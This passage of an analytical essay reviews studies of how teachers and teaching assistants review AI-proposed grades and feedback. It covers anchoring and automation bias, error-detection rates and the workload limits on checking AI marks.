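In the trial's one independent check on the AI, an expert judged 60 essays, 30 from each assignment, on all 35 items. This took more than 13 hours, or about 13 minutes an essay. The AI, running the same steps as in FeedbackWriter, matched the expert on 84.6% of the 2,100 judgements. Lu and colleagues cite this agreement as support for using the AI as a scorer, but it is also relevant to evaluating the assistants.

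If the expert was right, about 15.4% of the AI's judgements were wrong, or roughly five per essay. The assistants reversed 11.3% of all the judgements, so they caught at most 73% of the errors, or at most 53% if the lower count of reversals is correct. They caught fewer if some of their reversals made correct judgements wrong.

Better rubrics can't explain the whole pattern either. If the AI was wrong on only 2% of items in the second essay, as the reversals there would suggest, it must have been wrong on about 29% in the first to average 15.4% over both. The assistants reversed only about 13% in the first essay. So on at least one of the essays, they apparently let through many judgements that the expert would have changed.

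These estimates are rough because they rest on one expert and 60 essays, and some of the differences may concern items on which competent graders would disagree. A separate accuracy figure for each essay would make the estimates much more precise, but Lu and colleagues give one figure for both.

They also cite the 88.7% agreement rate as evidence that the AI's judgements are valid. This is less convincing than the expert's check, because the expert's ratings were meant as an independent standard, while the assistants were responding to verdicts already on their screens. A wrong verdict that an assistant skipped counted as agreement, just like a right verdict that an assistant had carefully confirmed.

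The same doubt applies to the finding that assistants using FeedbackWriter gave scores more consistent with one another than assistants working without it did. The AI may have helped them all apply the rubric properly, and one assistant said it helped her "grade exactly to the rubric". But its verdicts may also have anchored them. If the AI was too strict on some item, assistants who followed it would agree with each other and all be too strict.

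### Better drafts, but no time saved

Students who received feedback through FeedbackWriter improved their drafts more than students whose assistants worked without the AI. Their average score rose from 47% to 69%, compared with 50% to 67% for the other group. Lu and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.50 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

An AI awarded those scores, following the same steps as the AI that had helped write the feedback. The feedback listed the items that AI had marked as missing, and the scoring AI then checked whether the revision included them. A student who added a phrase that the scoring AI accepted but an economist would not have accepted was counted as having improved.

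Lu and colleagues had practical reasons for this choice. The assistants' scores varied too much, their marks on first drafts were provisional, and having one person score every essay was not feasible. They also argue that an AI's known bias towards its own writing matters less here, because students wrote the essays and the feedback gave hints rather than solutions. That argument is reasonable, but it does not address errors that the feedback and the scorer share.

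People graded the test that students took after revising, without knowing which kind of feedback each student had received. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision offers too little practice on any single concept to affect a test score, and they may well be right. Still, the benefit appeared only on the measure that an AI scored.

Neither result is much evidence of the quality of the assistants' review. No group of students received the AI's comments directly, so the trial cannot show how much the assistants added. Drafts improved more when assistants inserted more of the AI's critical comments, which suggests that at least part of the gain came from the comments.

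Grading took about as long with the AI as without it, measured by the time between the first and last logged action on each essay, although one assistant described giving feedback as "much quicker with the AI". In that time, assistants using the AI sent more comments on first drafts, averaging 10.5 on the first essay and 15.1 on the second, against 6.6 and 7.5 without it.

The time result is some evidence that the assistants read the AI's verdicts. Approving 35 verdicts without reading them takes seconds, so a group that did so should have finished early. Lu and colleagues say the assistants spent much of their time checking the suggestions one by one and editing. However, the logs do not separate time spent checking verdicts from time spent choosing and rewording comments, and the assistants were sending nearly twice as many words, which may explain some of the time.

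### Drafts that arrive after the grade

In a field experiment at Princeton, an AI drafted comments on students' answers but played no part in grading them. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, studied 11 teaching assistants and 88 students in a machine learning course where written comments were optional and had always been rare. A teaching assistant graded each answer and clicked "Done Grading". For a randomly chosen half of the answers, an AI-drafted comment then appeared, which the teaching assistant could use, edit or ignore. The course instructors asked for this order because they worried that teaching assistants would rely too much on the AI.

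The drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points and lengthened feedback by about 40 characters on average, counting answers without a comment as zero. The time assistants spent per character did not change significantly, so they probably spent more time on feedback overall because they wrote more. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that the drafts helped people get started but did not spare them the work of checking and adapting.

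When assistants had a draft and chose to send a comment, they used the draft in 54% of cases. The rate was 60% on the first homework, rose to 78% on the second and fell to 34% by the fourth. Some assistants attributed the decline to heavier workloads late in the semester. In Tutoria, a teacher short of time might send the AI's comment unread. At Princeton, sending nothing was easiest, so the same pressure would reduce the use of AI text.

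The comments that assistants sent had an average overlap of 0.60 with the AI's drafts, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. Mahinpei and colleagues interpret this as a sign that assistants adapted the drafts instead of copying them, and several assistants described working that way. The average is not conclusive, because it includes comments that assistants said they had written without the draft, and a mix of exact copies and original comments could produce the same number.

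Graduate assistants used the drafts in 82% of cases and undergraduates in 41%. The graduates also stayed closer to the AI's wording, yet they rated the drafts less useful, at 2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.3 from the undergraduates. The ratings cover every draft, while the usage figures cover only cases where the assistant sent a comment, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, it appears that people can use AI text heavily without rating it highly.

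Unlike the other logs, the experiment also recorded disagreement about grades the assistants had already given. In 3.9% of the answers that came with a draft, or about 55 of 1,410, assistants reported that they would have given a lower grade after reading it. In these cases, the draft served as a check on the assistant's grading. One assistant said that he sometimes missed small errors in long answers when he got "lazy with grading", and that the draft would sometimes catch them. The disagreement was easy to see because the assistants had chosen a grade before they read the draft. FeedbackWriter has no record of whether an assistant adopted the AI's verdict without forming her own.

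### Teachers who say they distrust the scores

Teachers in the Washington state pilot distrusted the platform's scores and sound much more vigilant than the Tutoria logs suggest. They told Tian and colleagues that they wanted a person to oversee the grading. An engineering teacher compared the AI to a new teaching assistant that gives quick first comments, "but I still review and make final grading decisions." A maths teacher said the tool saved time only if its comments matched what he would have written, since otherwise he had to redo them.

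Their students wanted this too. One science teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than hers, but when she asked her class whether it could grade all their work, every student said no. They wanted to know that she was reading their work and would see their jokes.

In the typical classroom, the AI nevertheless graded 92% of submitted work. This figure doesn't show how often teachers accepted the AI's scores, because they could change a score afterwards and students could also start the AI grading themselves. Tian and colleagues do not report how many scores teachers changed, so we can't compare what the teachers said with what they did. The closest evidence is a survey in which most of the teachers who used the AI's rubrics reported making minor changes to them, and none reported a major one.

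The interviews warrant some caution. The teachers had volunteered, their districts had an agreement with the company behind the platform, and they met every week with researchers who asked how they were using it. *AI as a Teaching Partner*, the longer report on the pilot, lists its reliance on teachers' own accounts as a limitation, and four of its nine authors worked for the company. It also found that 57% of the teachers had never used AI in assessment before, so most were describing their first few weeks with such a tool, when people might be expected to check its proposals most closely.

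But the pilot and the logs do not necessarily conflict. The Washington teachers distrusted scores but valued comments, and it was comments that the Tutoria teachers passed on unchanged. The same teacher could sensibly rewrite half of an AI's scores and send nearly all of its comments.

### What an acceptance rate can show

The rates from these studies depend heavily on what the software did with an output that the reviewer left alone, so they may not measure the same thing.

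| Study | What the AI produced | If the reviewer left it alone | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borchers and colleagues | A comment based on the teacher's own tag | The student received it as written | 77.8% unchanged |
| Lu and colleagues | A verdict on each rubric item | The verdict stood | 88.7% kept |
| Lu and colleagues | A comment on each rubric item | The student did not receive it | 82% of inserted comments, including stock ones, unedited |
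| Mahinpei and colleagues | A comment drafted after grading | The student did not receive it | Used in 54% of the comments sent |

None of these studies included planted errors, so they don't show how many wrong outputs the reviewers noticed. Tutoria's 78% could come from teachers who rewrote every wrong comment or from teachers who only trimmed long ones.

The rate at which teachers change grades is more useful once someone has measured how often the AI is wrong. The Michigan expert's 60 essays are enough to set a rough upper limit on how many of the AI's errors the assistants caught, and a department could do the same with its own sample. Because this is only an upper limit, it can show that review is poor but not that it is good.

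A school can also learn more from changes than from acceptances, since someone had to decide to make each change. Lu and colleagues recommend looking for rubric items on which people and the AI keep disagreeing, because their wording is often unclear. A head of department could use the logs this way without drawing conclusions about individual teachers.

For an individual teacher, the number of outputs she has reviewed matters as much as the share she changed. Leaving three comments unchanged means nothing, but leaving 300 verdicts unchanged from an AI that is wrong on 15% of them would mean she had let about 45 errors through. Most teachers will fall somewhere between these cases, with a few changes made and no record of what they missed. The way to find out whether such a teacher would notice a wrong mark is to test her with marks already known to be wrong.

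## Whether teachers correct wrong marks

Suppose an essay deserves 14 out of 20, the AI proposes 9, and the teacher raises the mark to 12. She has overridden the AI, but the student still gets two marks less than the essay deserves.

Anchoring and automation bias could both have kept her mark low. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen, would have drawn her towards the 9 even if a colleague had proposed it. Automation bias would have drawn her closer still because the 9 came from a machine. Since both effects would have lowered her mark, researchers cannot separate them by only showing teachers a wrong AI mark and recording what they do.

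### Anchoring as a weight

A simple formula describes the teacher's compromise:

Final mark = own mark + *w* × (proposed mark − own mark)

Her "own mark" is the one she would have given without seeing the proposal, and *w* is the weight she gives the proposal. She ignores the proposal if *w* is 0 and rubber-stamps it if *w* is 1, adopting it whatever she thinks of the essay. In the example, her own mark was 14 and *w* was 0.4, so she gave 14 + 0.4 × (9 − 14) = 12.

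The same formula separates anchoring from automation bias. Suppose she would have given a colleague's 9 a weight of 0.4 but gives the AI's 9 a weight of 0.5. Her final mark falls from 12 to 11.5. Anchoring then lowers the student's mark by two, and automation bias lowers it by another half mark.

It is reasonable for teachers to give the AI's mark some weight. If the teacher and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the average of their marks (*w* = 0.5) has a typical error about 30% smaller than either mark alone. But averaging works much less well against an error that affects the whole class in the same way. If the AI marks every essay three points too low, a teacher with a *w* of 0.5 passes on 1.5 points of that error to every student.

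Anchoring is one of the better-established findings in the psychology of judgement. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered set of experiments with 1,968 participants, tested what makes it stronger or weaker. More extreme numbers had larger effects, which the formula predicts even if *w* stays the same. Anchoring was also stronger when people had other demands on their attention, and weaker among people who felt they knew more about the subject. An expert teacher may therefore resist a wrong mark better than a new teaching assistant, at least when she isn't tired or distracted.

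*w* is hard to measure because nobody can observe the mark a teacher would have given without the proposal. Asking her after she has seen the 9 doesn't help, because the 9 may affect her answer too. Researchers therefore need a comparison group of teachers who mark the same work without seeing the proposal.

### Examiners who can see the first mark

English exam boards collected this kind of data long before AI grading, to find out whether a second examiner should see the first one's marks. In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (1979), Murphy had two senior examiners re-mark photocopies of 200 GCE scripts. Murphy removed the original marks and comments from half of the copies.

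Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) reports that examiners' marks differed from the original marks by an average of 2.74 marks when they could see the originals and 5.51 when they could not. The correlation between the original and new marks was 0.94 in the first case and 0.87 in the second.

*Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (Vidal Rodeiro, 2007) repeated the comparison with 200 scripts from each of two GCSE exams, which English pupils take at about 16. Two senior examiners in each subject re-marked half the scripts with the original marks visible and the other half with them hidden. In Classical Greek, the examiners gave 17% of scripts exactly the original mark when it was hidden and 50% when it was visible. In English, where marking involves more judgement, the figures were 3% and 36%.

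These results give a rough estimate of *w*. According to the formula, the distance between the final mark and the proposed one is (1 − *w*) times the distance between the examiner's own mark and the proposed one. In Murphy's figures, the first distance is 2.74, from the sighted re-marks, and the second is 5.51, from the blind re-marks. This makes 1 − *w* equal to 2.74 ÷ 5.51, or about 0.50, so *w* is also about 0.50.

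| Exam | Average difference, first mark hidden | Average difference, first mark visible | Implied *w* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murphy, GCE scripts | 5.51 | 2.74 | 0.50 |
| Vidal Rodeiro, Classical Greek (out of 60) | 1.97 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Vidal Rodeiro, English (out of 40) | 5.64 | 1.84 | 0.67 |

The examiners thus gave the first mark between half and two-thirds of the weight. These averages probably combine many scripts on which the examiner simply agreed with the first mark and some on which she gave a very different one. The examiners also saw the first marker's comments, which may have pointed out things they would otherwise have missed. Vidal Rodeiro suggests that either the second examiners could not help being influenced, or they saw why the first mark was right and were happy to agree.

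One result from the English scripts is harder to explain as agreement with good reasons. Marking blind, the senior examiners gave an average of 25.3 out of 40, compared with 22.1 from the original markers. When they could see the original marks on the same set of scripts, they gave 22.7. Their own standard was evidently more generous, but with the marks visible they made only about a fifth of the adjustment it implied. A teacher reviewing a harsh AI's marks could also adjust them too little, without realising that she would have marked the whole class more generously.

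Seeing the earlier marks also reduced the number of disputes that went to the principal examiner, who stepped in whenever the two marks for an English script differed by more than 4. This happened with 103 of the 200 blind re-marks but only 23 of the sighted ones. The examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see the earlier marks, although some had expected the annotated scripts to go faster.

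Garry, McCool and O'Neill found much the same in *Are Moderators Moderate?*, which tested university-style moderation on politics exams. Moderators, who could see the first grade and adjust it, changed it by less than the difference between two independent markers' grades. Ofqual also cites studies by Meadows and Baird in 2005 and Billington in 2012, in which senior examiners checked junior colleagues' marking with the marks visible and overestimated its accuracy. A school that judges its AI by how often teachers agree with it is likely to overestimate the AI's accuracy in the same way.

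*Examiners' annotations*, an article from Cambridge Assessment, reports the psychologist Donald Laming's suggestion that an earlier marker's notes influence an examiner most when the mark scheme leaves her unsure, because she can use them to settle the doubt. If that is right, a reviewer would rely on the AI most for the judgements where a second opinion would be most useful.

### When seeing the first mark helps

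An examiner who agrees more with the first mark is not necessarily less accurate. Ofqual tested this with 32 examiners and scripts from three exams whose results candidates had challenged the year before. It compared several ways of handling a challenge: a review with the original marks visible, a single blind re-mark, and two blind re-marks after which the examiners agreed on a mark. To judge accuracy, Ofqual estimated each script's "true score" by averaging all its independent blind marks.

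The two blind re-marks with discussion came closest to the true score. The sighted review came second, ahead of the single blind re-mark, even though the true score was an average of single blind re-marks, which should if anything have favoured the single blind re-mark. Ofqual suggests that a blind marker escapes the first marker's influence but introduces new errors. The sighted reviewer in effect combines two opinions, which tends to cancel out random errors.

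Ofqual also tested a rule that kept the original mark unless the reviewer's differed by more than a few points. The rule was meant to stop examiners from replacing one legitimate mark with another, but it made the marks less accurate. Small changes by an expert reviewer therefore seem to improve accuracy somewhat, even on essays where several marks are defensible.

These results support sighted review when the first marker is a good human examiner, but they only partly apply to AI. The original marks came from trained examiners, whose individual errors a second person could offset. An AI's errors are more likely to be consistently harsh or consistently lenient, as with the models Sunkavalli compared, and a reviewer influenced by the AI's mark does much less to offset errors of that kind.

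### The experiment with Greek teachers

The examiner studies concern marks that people had given. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether it matters that the mark comes from an AI. The participants were 1,339 working teachers from across Greece, recruited through school mailing lists, regional school boards and professional forums. They had been teaching for about 20 years on average.

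Each teacher saw one short piece of student work in her own subject, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The work had five parts, and a checklist showed whether each was correct. For about half of the teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed 5 was three points too harsh. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed 5 was three points too lenient.

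Goulas and colleagues also told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system had given the 5. The teacher then entered the mark she thought the work deserved, from 0 to 10. The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the absolute difference between her mark and the fair one.

| Proposed 5/10 was | Fair mark | Mean gap, colleague's label | Mean gap, AI label | Gap as a share of the 3-point error |
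| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 46% and 53% |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | 64% and 60% |

The AI label made teachers' corrections of harsh marks worse. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.300 points (95% confidence interval 0.104 to 0.496) after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. Their headline figure, a gap 22% larger under the AI label, comes from this estimate. The raw difference between the two averages is 0.200 points, or 14%. Both estimates are legitimate in a randomised experiment, and adjustment usually improves precision, but 22% is the less cautious figure.

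The label made no significant difference on lenient marks (estimate −0.108, interval −0.627 to 0.412). The interval is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result is not strong evidence that the label had no effect.

The shares in the last column need care because the gap ignores direction. A teacher who raises the 5 to 10 when the fair mark is 8 has a gap of 2, even though she overcorrected rather than deferred. This matters more for the lenient mark, where a teacher could in principle give a mark up to 8 points too high. The main result for harsh marks held when the researchers excluded marks beyond the fair one, and again when they moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

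An average gap also doesn't show how many teachers noticed the error. A gap of 1.5 could mean that every teacher raised the 5 to 6.5, or that half left it alone and half corrected it fully. The student would be treated quite differently in the two cases, and only the second would give a detection rate in the usual sense.

Even so, the table suggests that the label is the smaller part of the problem. When the harsh mark carried a colleague's name, teachers were still 1.384 points from the fair mark on average, even though they had a checklist showing that the student had got four out of five parts right. The AI label added 0.2 or 0.3 points to that gap. On these figures, most of the gap would remain even if a school removed all automation bias from its reviewers.

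### How large the anchoring was

The 46% and 53% can be read as values of *w* only if we assume teachers would have given an 8 without seeing a proposal. No group in the experiment marked the work without one. Some teachers might have given a 7 anyway, for example because they thought the missing part was the most important.

The estimate of *w* depends heavily on what marks the teachers would have given on their own. If we assume for simplicity that no teacher went above 8, the average final marks for the harsh case were 6.62 with the colleague's label and 6.42 with the AI's. If the teachers' own marks would have averaged 8, then *w* was 0.46 with the colleague's label and 0.53 with the AI's. If they would have averaged 7, *w* was 0.19 and 0.29. The 0.2-point difference in final marks between the labels, which the experiment was designed to measure, is the same either way.

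The missing group matters even more for lenient marks. Teachers may be reluctant to give anyone 2 out of 10, with or without a proposed 5, so the larger gaps in the lenient case could come from kindness as well as anchoring. Goulas and colleagues write that scepticism about lenient AI marks led teachers to "fully close the gap", but their table shows an average gap of 1.813 points out of 3. Teachers corrected the AI's lenient marks about as well as a colleague's, but left much of the error in place in both cases.

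The two cases also differ in the quality of the student's work, not only in the direction of the error. The researchers kept the proposed mark at 5 and changed the work, so the harsh mark always went with good work and the lenient mark with poor work. Labels can be compared fairly within each case because both groups saw the same work. Differences between the cases are harder to interpret, since teachers may treat strong and weak students differently.

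That second comparison is also somewhat uncertain statistically. The two estimates differ by about 0.41 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.28 if they are independent, so the difference would not be significant. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference from a model that combines all the teachers, which can account for similarities between teachers in the same county. The finding that teachers defer more to harsh AI marks is better supported than the finding that they defer *only* to harsh ones.

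The team's preregistered plan, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), was to split 600 teachers into two groups, one for each label, and compare how close they stayed to the first grader's mark. The public version describes "different hypothetical scenarios" but no separate tests of harsh and lenient marks. Running two tests increases the risk of a false positive, but the result for harsh marks has a *p* value of 0.003 and would easily remain significant after a correction for this.

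Whether overly harsh or overly generous AI marks matter more depends on the tool. AlGhamdi, whose AI grader was too generous, lists several earlier studies that found the same tendency. In one, ChatGPT 3.5 graded 3.1 percentage points higher than teachers, and in another, GPT-5 gave calculus answers an average of 7.89, compared with 7.35 from teaching assistants. With tools like these, teachers' greater deference to harsh marks would affect fewer grades. But other models grade harshly, as ChatGPT did in the ETS researchers' test, and a teacher who defers can do the most harm to students whose marks are too low.

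### Which teachers deferred most

For harsh marks, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label separately by teacher group. The label widened the gap by 0.463 points among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.533 among humanities teachers and 0.486 among those who rated their technological literacy highest. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower.

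Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* presents this as a finding that younger, better qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The estimates do not quite support that, because they compare how a group treats the AI's mark with how the same group treats a colleague's. A group could show a large effect because it corrects the AI's marks badly or because it corrects colleagues' marks unusually well.

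Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues say that some confidence intervals overlap, such as those for age, and urge caution about the comparisons. "Low" technological literacy is also relative. Teachers rated themselves from −5 to +5, and the median was 4, so many in the lower group must have been fairly confident too.

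The result for humanities teachers would make sense if people rely more on a proposed mark when the criteria leave room for judgement, as Laming suggested for examiners. But the checklist determined which answers were right in every subject, so these teachers had less room for judgement than they would when marking a real essay. A head of department would be unwise to choose reviewers by age or subject on this evidence.

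### Why a harsh AI mark might persuade

After entering a mark, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, fairness, good intentions, responsibility, and understanding of the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to explain why the label mattered. In the harsh case, they attribute 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These figures total more than 100% because the ratings overlap heavily and they analysed each one separately.

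The paper's explanation is that teachers thought the harsh AI was a capable grader and so did not change its mark. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case.

The analysis multiplies the effect of the AI label on the ability rating by the relationship between the ability rating and the gap. In the harsh case, the product is positive (0.218), so the two must have the same sign. If the AI label lowered ability ratings, teachers who thought the grader more able must have left smaller gaps, which is the opposite of deference. For those teachers to have left larger gaps, as the explanation requires, the label must have raised the ratings.

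The paper tries to resolve this inconsistency by noting that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI by a smaller margin in the harsh case than in the lenient one, as though harshness made the AI seem more competent. But they still rated the colleague as more able in the harsh case, so the smaller margin cannot reverse the sign in an analysis of that case alone unless adjusting for teachers' characteristics had an unusually strong effect. The team has deposited the anonymised responses, so other researchers can check both links.

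Another of the paper's findings suggests a different explanation. Teachers' opinion of a colleague depended on whether the colleague's mark was harsh or lenient, but their opinion of the AI stayed about the same. The colleague's lead may have shrunk because teachers thought less of a harsh colleague rather than because they thought more of a harsh AI. A teacher might attribute a colleague's 5 to personal severity and correct it, but assume that the AI's 5 follows from some rule. This would fit the main result, though the experiment did not test it.

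Teachers gave the ratings after marking, so the ratings may partly be justifications of their marks. A teacher who has just left a proposed 5 unchanged has a reason to describe whoever proposed it as competent. Goulas and colleagues accept that the ratings are only suggestive evidence of what caused teachers to defer.

On average, the teachers were neutral about whether AI can grade fairly (0.03 on a scale from −5 to +5) and somewhat unwilling to let it grade (−1.03 on the same scale). Megalokonomou drew a strong conclusion in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026): "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

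Her remark accurately describes the averages, since teachers as a group rated the AI lower and corrected its harsh marks less. The averages don't show that the most distrustful teachers were the least vigilant, because that would require comparing teachers with one another. But in the paper's comparison for the lenient case, teachers who thought less of the grader made better corrections.

### Whether sceptics catch more errors

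Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, compared individual reviewers, and their results favour the sceptics. They hired 2,784 people through Prolific, a website for small paid tasks, to mark as correct or incorrect ten figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and knew which were wrong.

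A week before the task, some participants had filled in a survey about AI, apparently for an unrelated purpose. Those with a more negative view of AI missed fewer wrong figures. They also rejected more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. Since the survey came first, they could not have been answering to justify their work on the task, which is an advantage over the ratings in the Greek experiment.

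Beck and colleagues had attitude scores for only 1,230 participants (44%), because fewer of the people they had surveyed took up the task than expected. They did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from other participants in other ways, although the pattern held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

The task also favoured sceptical people, because four of the seven figures on which the researchers scored each person were wrong. Rejecting correct marks does more damage when the AI is more accurate, so a suspicious teacher may improve the marks from a poor AI but worsen those from a good one.

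The researchers had planted the errors, so they could report how often reviewers caught each kind. Reviewers caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In one table, the suggested figure was correct but took specialist knowledge to confirm, and only 21% of reviewers accepted it.

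Teachers who review grades probably also catch wrong totals more often than misjudged arguments. They should catch more of the harder errors than the online workers did, because they know their subject far better than those workers know emissions accounting. A teaching assistant who reviews work outside her field may not do much better than 31%.

Early mistakes by the AI did not make participants more careful. The first three suggestions were wrong for half of them and correct for the other half, yet the two groups performed about equally well afterwards. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference either. The task had only ten items, so we can infer little about a teacher on her hundredth essay, but the findings do suggest that a few obvious mistakes at the start of a batch will not by themselves make a reviewer more careful.

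People who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures than people who only had to click "incorrect". They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy was similar (68% against 66%). Teachers who reject an AI's mark are always in the first group's position, because they have to supply another mark.

Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so their experiment cannot measure anchoring either. They warn that agreement between people who review the same AI output can make quality seem higher than it is. The same warning applies to the closer agreement among the assistants who used FeedbackWriter.

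### From vignettes to real students

Each teacher in the Greek experiment graded one piece of work by a fictional student, in a survey that took a median of 7.2 minutes. Goulas and colleagues point out that the checklist made the fair mark easy to infer. They argue that teachers who miss an error this visible are even less likely to detect a subtle one.

That is plausible, but someone filling in a short survey may also try less hard than someone deciding a real pupil's grade. English examiners seem to behave differently when a candidate is waiting for the result. Phillips reported in *Schools Week* on a study, described in a talk by Ofqual's chair, in which examiners re-marking papers for live appeals were more generous than different examiners who looked at the papers later in a controlled study. If teachers are also more generous when the students are real, they might correct harsh marks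 more readily than in the experiment and lenient marks even less.

Two further trials by members of the same team could fill some of the gaps. In one, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), the researchers hoped to recruit about 1,500 teachers and have each grade several short pieces of work. Teachers would see either no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with a brief explanation, and some of the AI marks would be wrong.

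The group without an AI mark would let the team calculate *w*. If teachers gave a piece of work 7 on average without help, and 6 on average after seeing an AI mark of 5, they would have given the AI's mark half the weight. Mixing right and wrong marks would also show whether teachers can tell them apart, which the first experiment could not show because every proposed mark was wrong. The team planned to finish in January 2026, but the registration lists no results.

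The larger trial is Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), with a planned sample of 3,000 teachers who would each mark one real handwritten script. A thousand would work without AI, a thousand could consult an ordinary chatbot, and a thousand could consult an assistant trained for the task. Half of the trained assistants would give fair guidance and half would be systematically harsh. The researchers would also vary the student's name at random to test whether it changes the marks teachers give identical work, and whether AI reduces or increases that effect.

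This design is closer to real grading than a design with a checklist and a proposed 5. Comparing the fair and harsh assistants would show how much an AI's severity affects teachers' marks, with the teachers without AI as the baseline. The trial has no systematically lenient assistant, so it cannot settle whether teachers defer less to generous AI marks than to harsh ones. Data collection was due to end on 10 July 2026, and the registration lists no results for this trial either.

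## What workload and rare errors do to checking

Each teacher in the Greek experiment reviewed one short piece of work. A teacher with five classes may have 150 essays to return, and she may be using AI because she has no time to mark them all herself. A simple argument suggests that her review is bound to be poor:

- Schools and teachers adopt AI grading to save time.
- Reading the students' work takes up much of the time spent on grading.
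- Teachers can therefore save a lot of time only by reading less.
- A reviewer who has not read the work cannot catch most of the errors in its mark.

If all of this is true, a school can have large savings or meaningful review, but not both.

### The arithmetic of saved time

Suppose a teacher normally spends 10 minutes on each of 150 essays, or 25 hours in total. She reads for 6 of those minutes and spends the other 4 deciding the mark and writing comments. If the AI takes over everything except the reading, she still needs 15 hours. She can save at most 10 hours, or 40%, unless she spends less time reading.

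| Time saved | Hours left | Minutes per essay | Essays she could read in full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20 | 8 | 150 |
| 40% | 15 | 6 | 150 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 | 100 |
| 80% | 5 | 2 | 50 |

The table's 40% saving is optimistic, because it leaves the teacher no time to compare the essay with the rubric, read the AI's comments or correct anything. If those tasks take 2 minutes an essay, she can save at most 20% while still reading everything. In general, if reading takes a share *r* of the original grading time and checking the AI's output takes a further share *c*, the largest saving that still allows full reading is 1 − *r* − *c*.

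The conclusion depends on the assumed 6 minutes. If reading took 2 minutes and checking took 1, the teacher could save 70% of her time and still read every essay. Jen Roberts, the San Diego teacher who reads and scores short paragraphs before the AI writes the feedback, seems to be in this position. Her estimated saving of up to 70 or 80% implies that reading and scoring took no more than 20 or 30% of her time. By contrast, the expert who checked the AI in the FeedbackWriter trial needed about 13 minutes an essay to judge the rubric items. The workload argument is therefore much stronger for long essays than for short answers.

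A teacher can catch some errors without reading the essays. She can spot a total that doesn't add up, a mark on the wrong scale, or a 7 for a student who usually gets 16. If the class average is three points lower than last time, she may suspect that the AI is harsh. But these checks would not reveal an ordinary-looking 12 for an essay that deserved 15, or credit for a well-phrased claim that is false.

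### How long marking takes, and what AI saves

The OECD's *The demands of teaching*, which uses a 2024 survey of lower secondary teachers, reports that full-time teachers spend an average of 9% of their working time on marking, compared with 43% on teaching and 14% on lesson planning. Tushara's *S'pore teachers teach and mark less, but work longer* gives an average working week of 41 hours from the same survey, so marking takes a little under 4 hours a week. Since 2018, marking time has risen in 16 education systems and fallen in six.

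Teachers in England seem to spend longer, at more than 6 hours a week according to a 2019 government estimate cited in *'They want You to Read Their Work'* (Doyle, Nash and colleagues, 2025). In Australia, 23% of full-time secondary classroom teachers and 11% of primary ones spent 10 hours or more a week on marking in 2024, according to AITSL's *National trends teacher workforce* (2026).

Many teachers want to spend less time marking. Across OECD systems, 40% describe too much marking as a source of stress. IFF Research and UCL Institute of Education's *Working lives of teachers and leaders* (2025) found that 38% of teachers and middle leaders in English state schools thought they spent too much time on it, down from 46% in 2022. The survey's longer write-up, the *WLTL Wave 4 research report*, puts the figure for secondary schools at 44%. Doyle and colleagues describe a study in which one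 extra hour of marking a week was associated with a larger drop in teachers' wellbeing than four extra hours of teaching. Reducing this work is a reasonable aim, and most schools would soon abandon a review process that ignored it.

The most widely quoted figure for time saved comes from Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 US teachers. Those who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, and those who used it monthly estimated 2.9 hours. These estimates cover every use of AI, including lesson planning, worksheets and administration. Only 16% of teachers used AI to grade at least once a month, so most of the 5.9 hours probably came from other tasks. The average OECD teacher spends less than 5.9 hours a week on all marking.

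The hours are also the teachers' own estimates, and people can misjudge this, as one of the FeedbackWriter assistants apparently did.

Doyle and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that successful AI tools could save the average teacher about 3 hours of marking a week. That would be about half of the 6 hours that teachers in England were spending on it. The two numbers come from different sources and may not describe the same teachers. But if schools hope to save roughly half of marking time, the hypothetical teacher with 150 essays could do so only by spending less time reading them.

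Some people use these tools for reasons other than saving time. In Gallup's survey, 57% of the teachers who used AI for grading and feedback said it improved the quality of that work. The workload argument does not apply to a school that brings in AI to give students fuller comments and leaves teachers the same number of hours.

### A portfolio in 13 minutes

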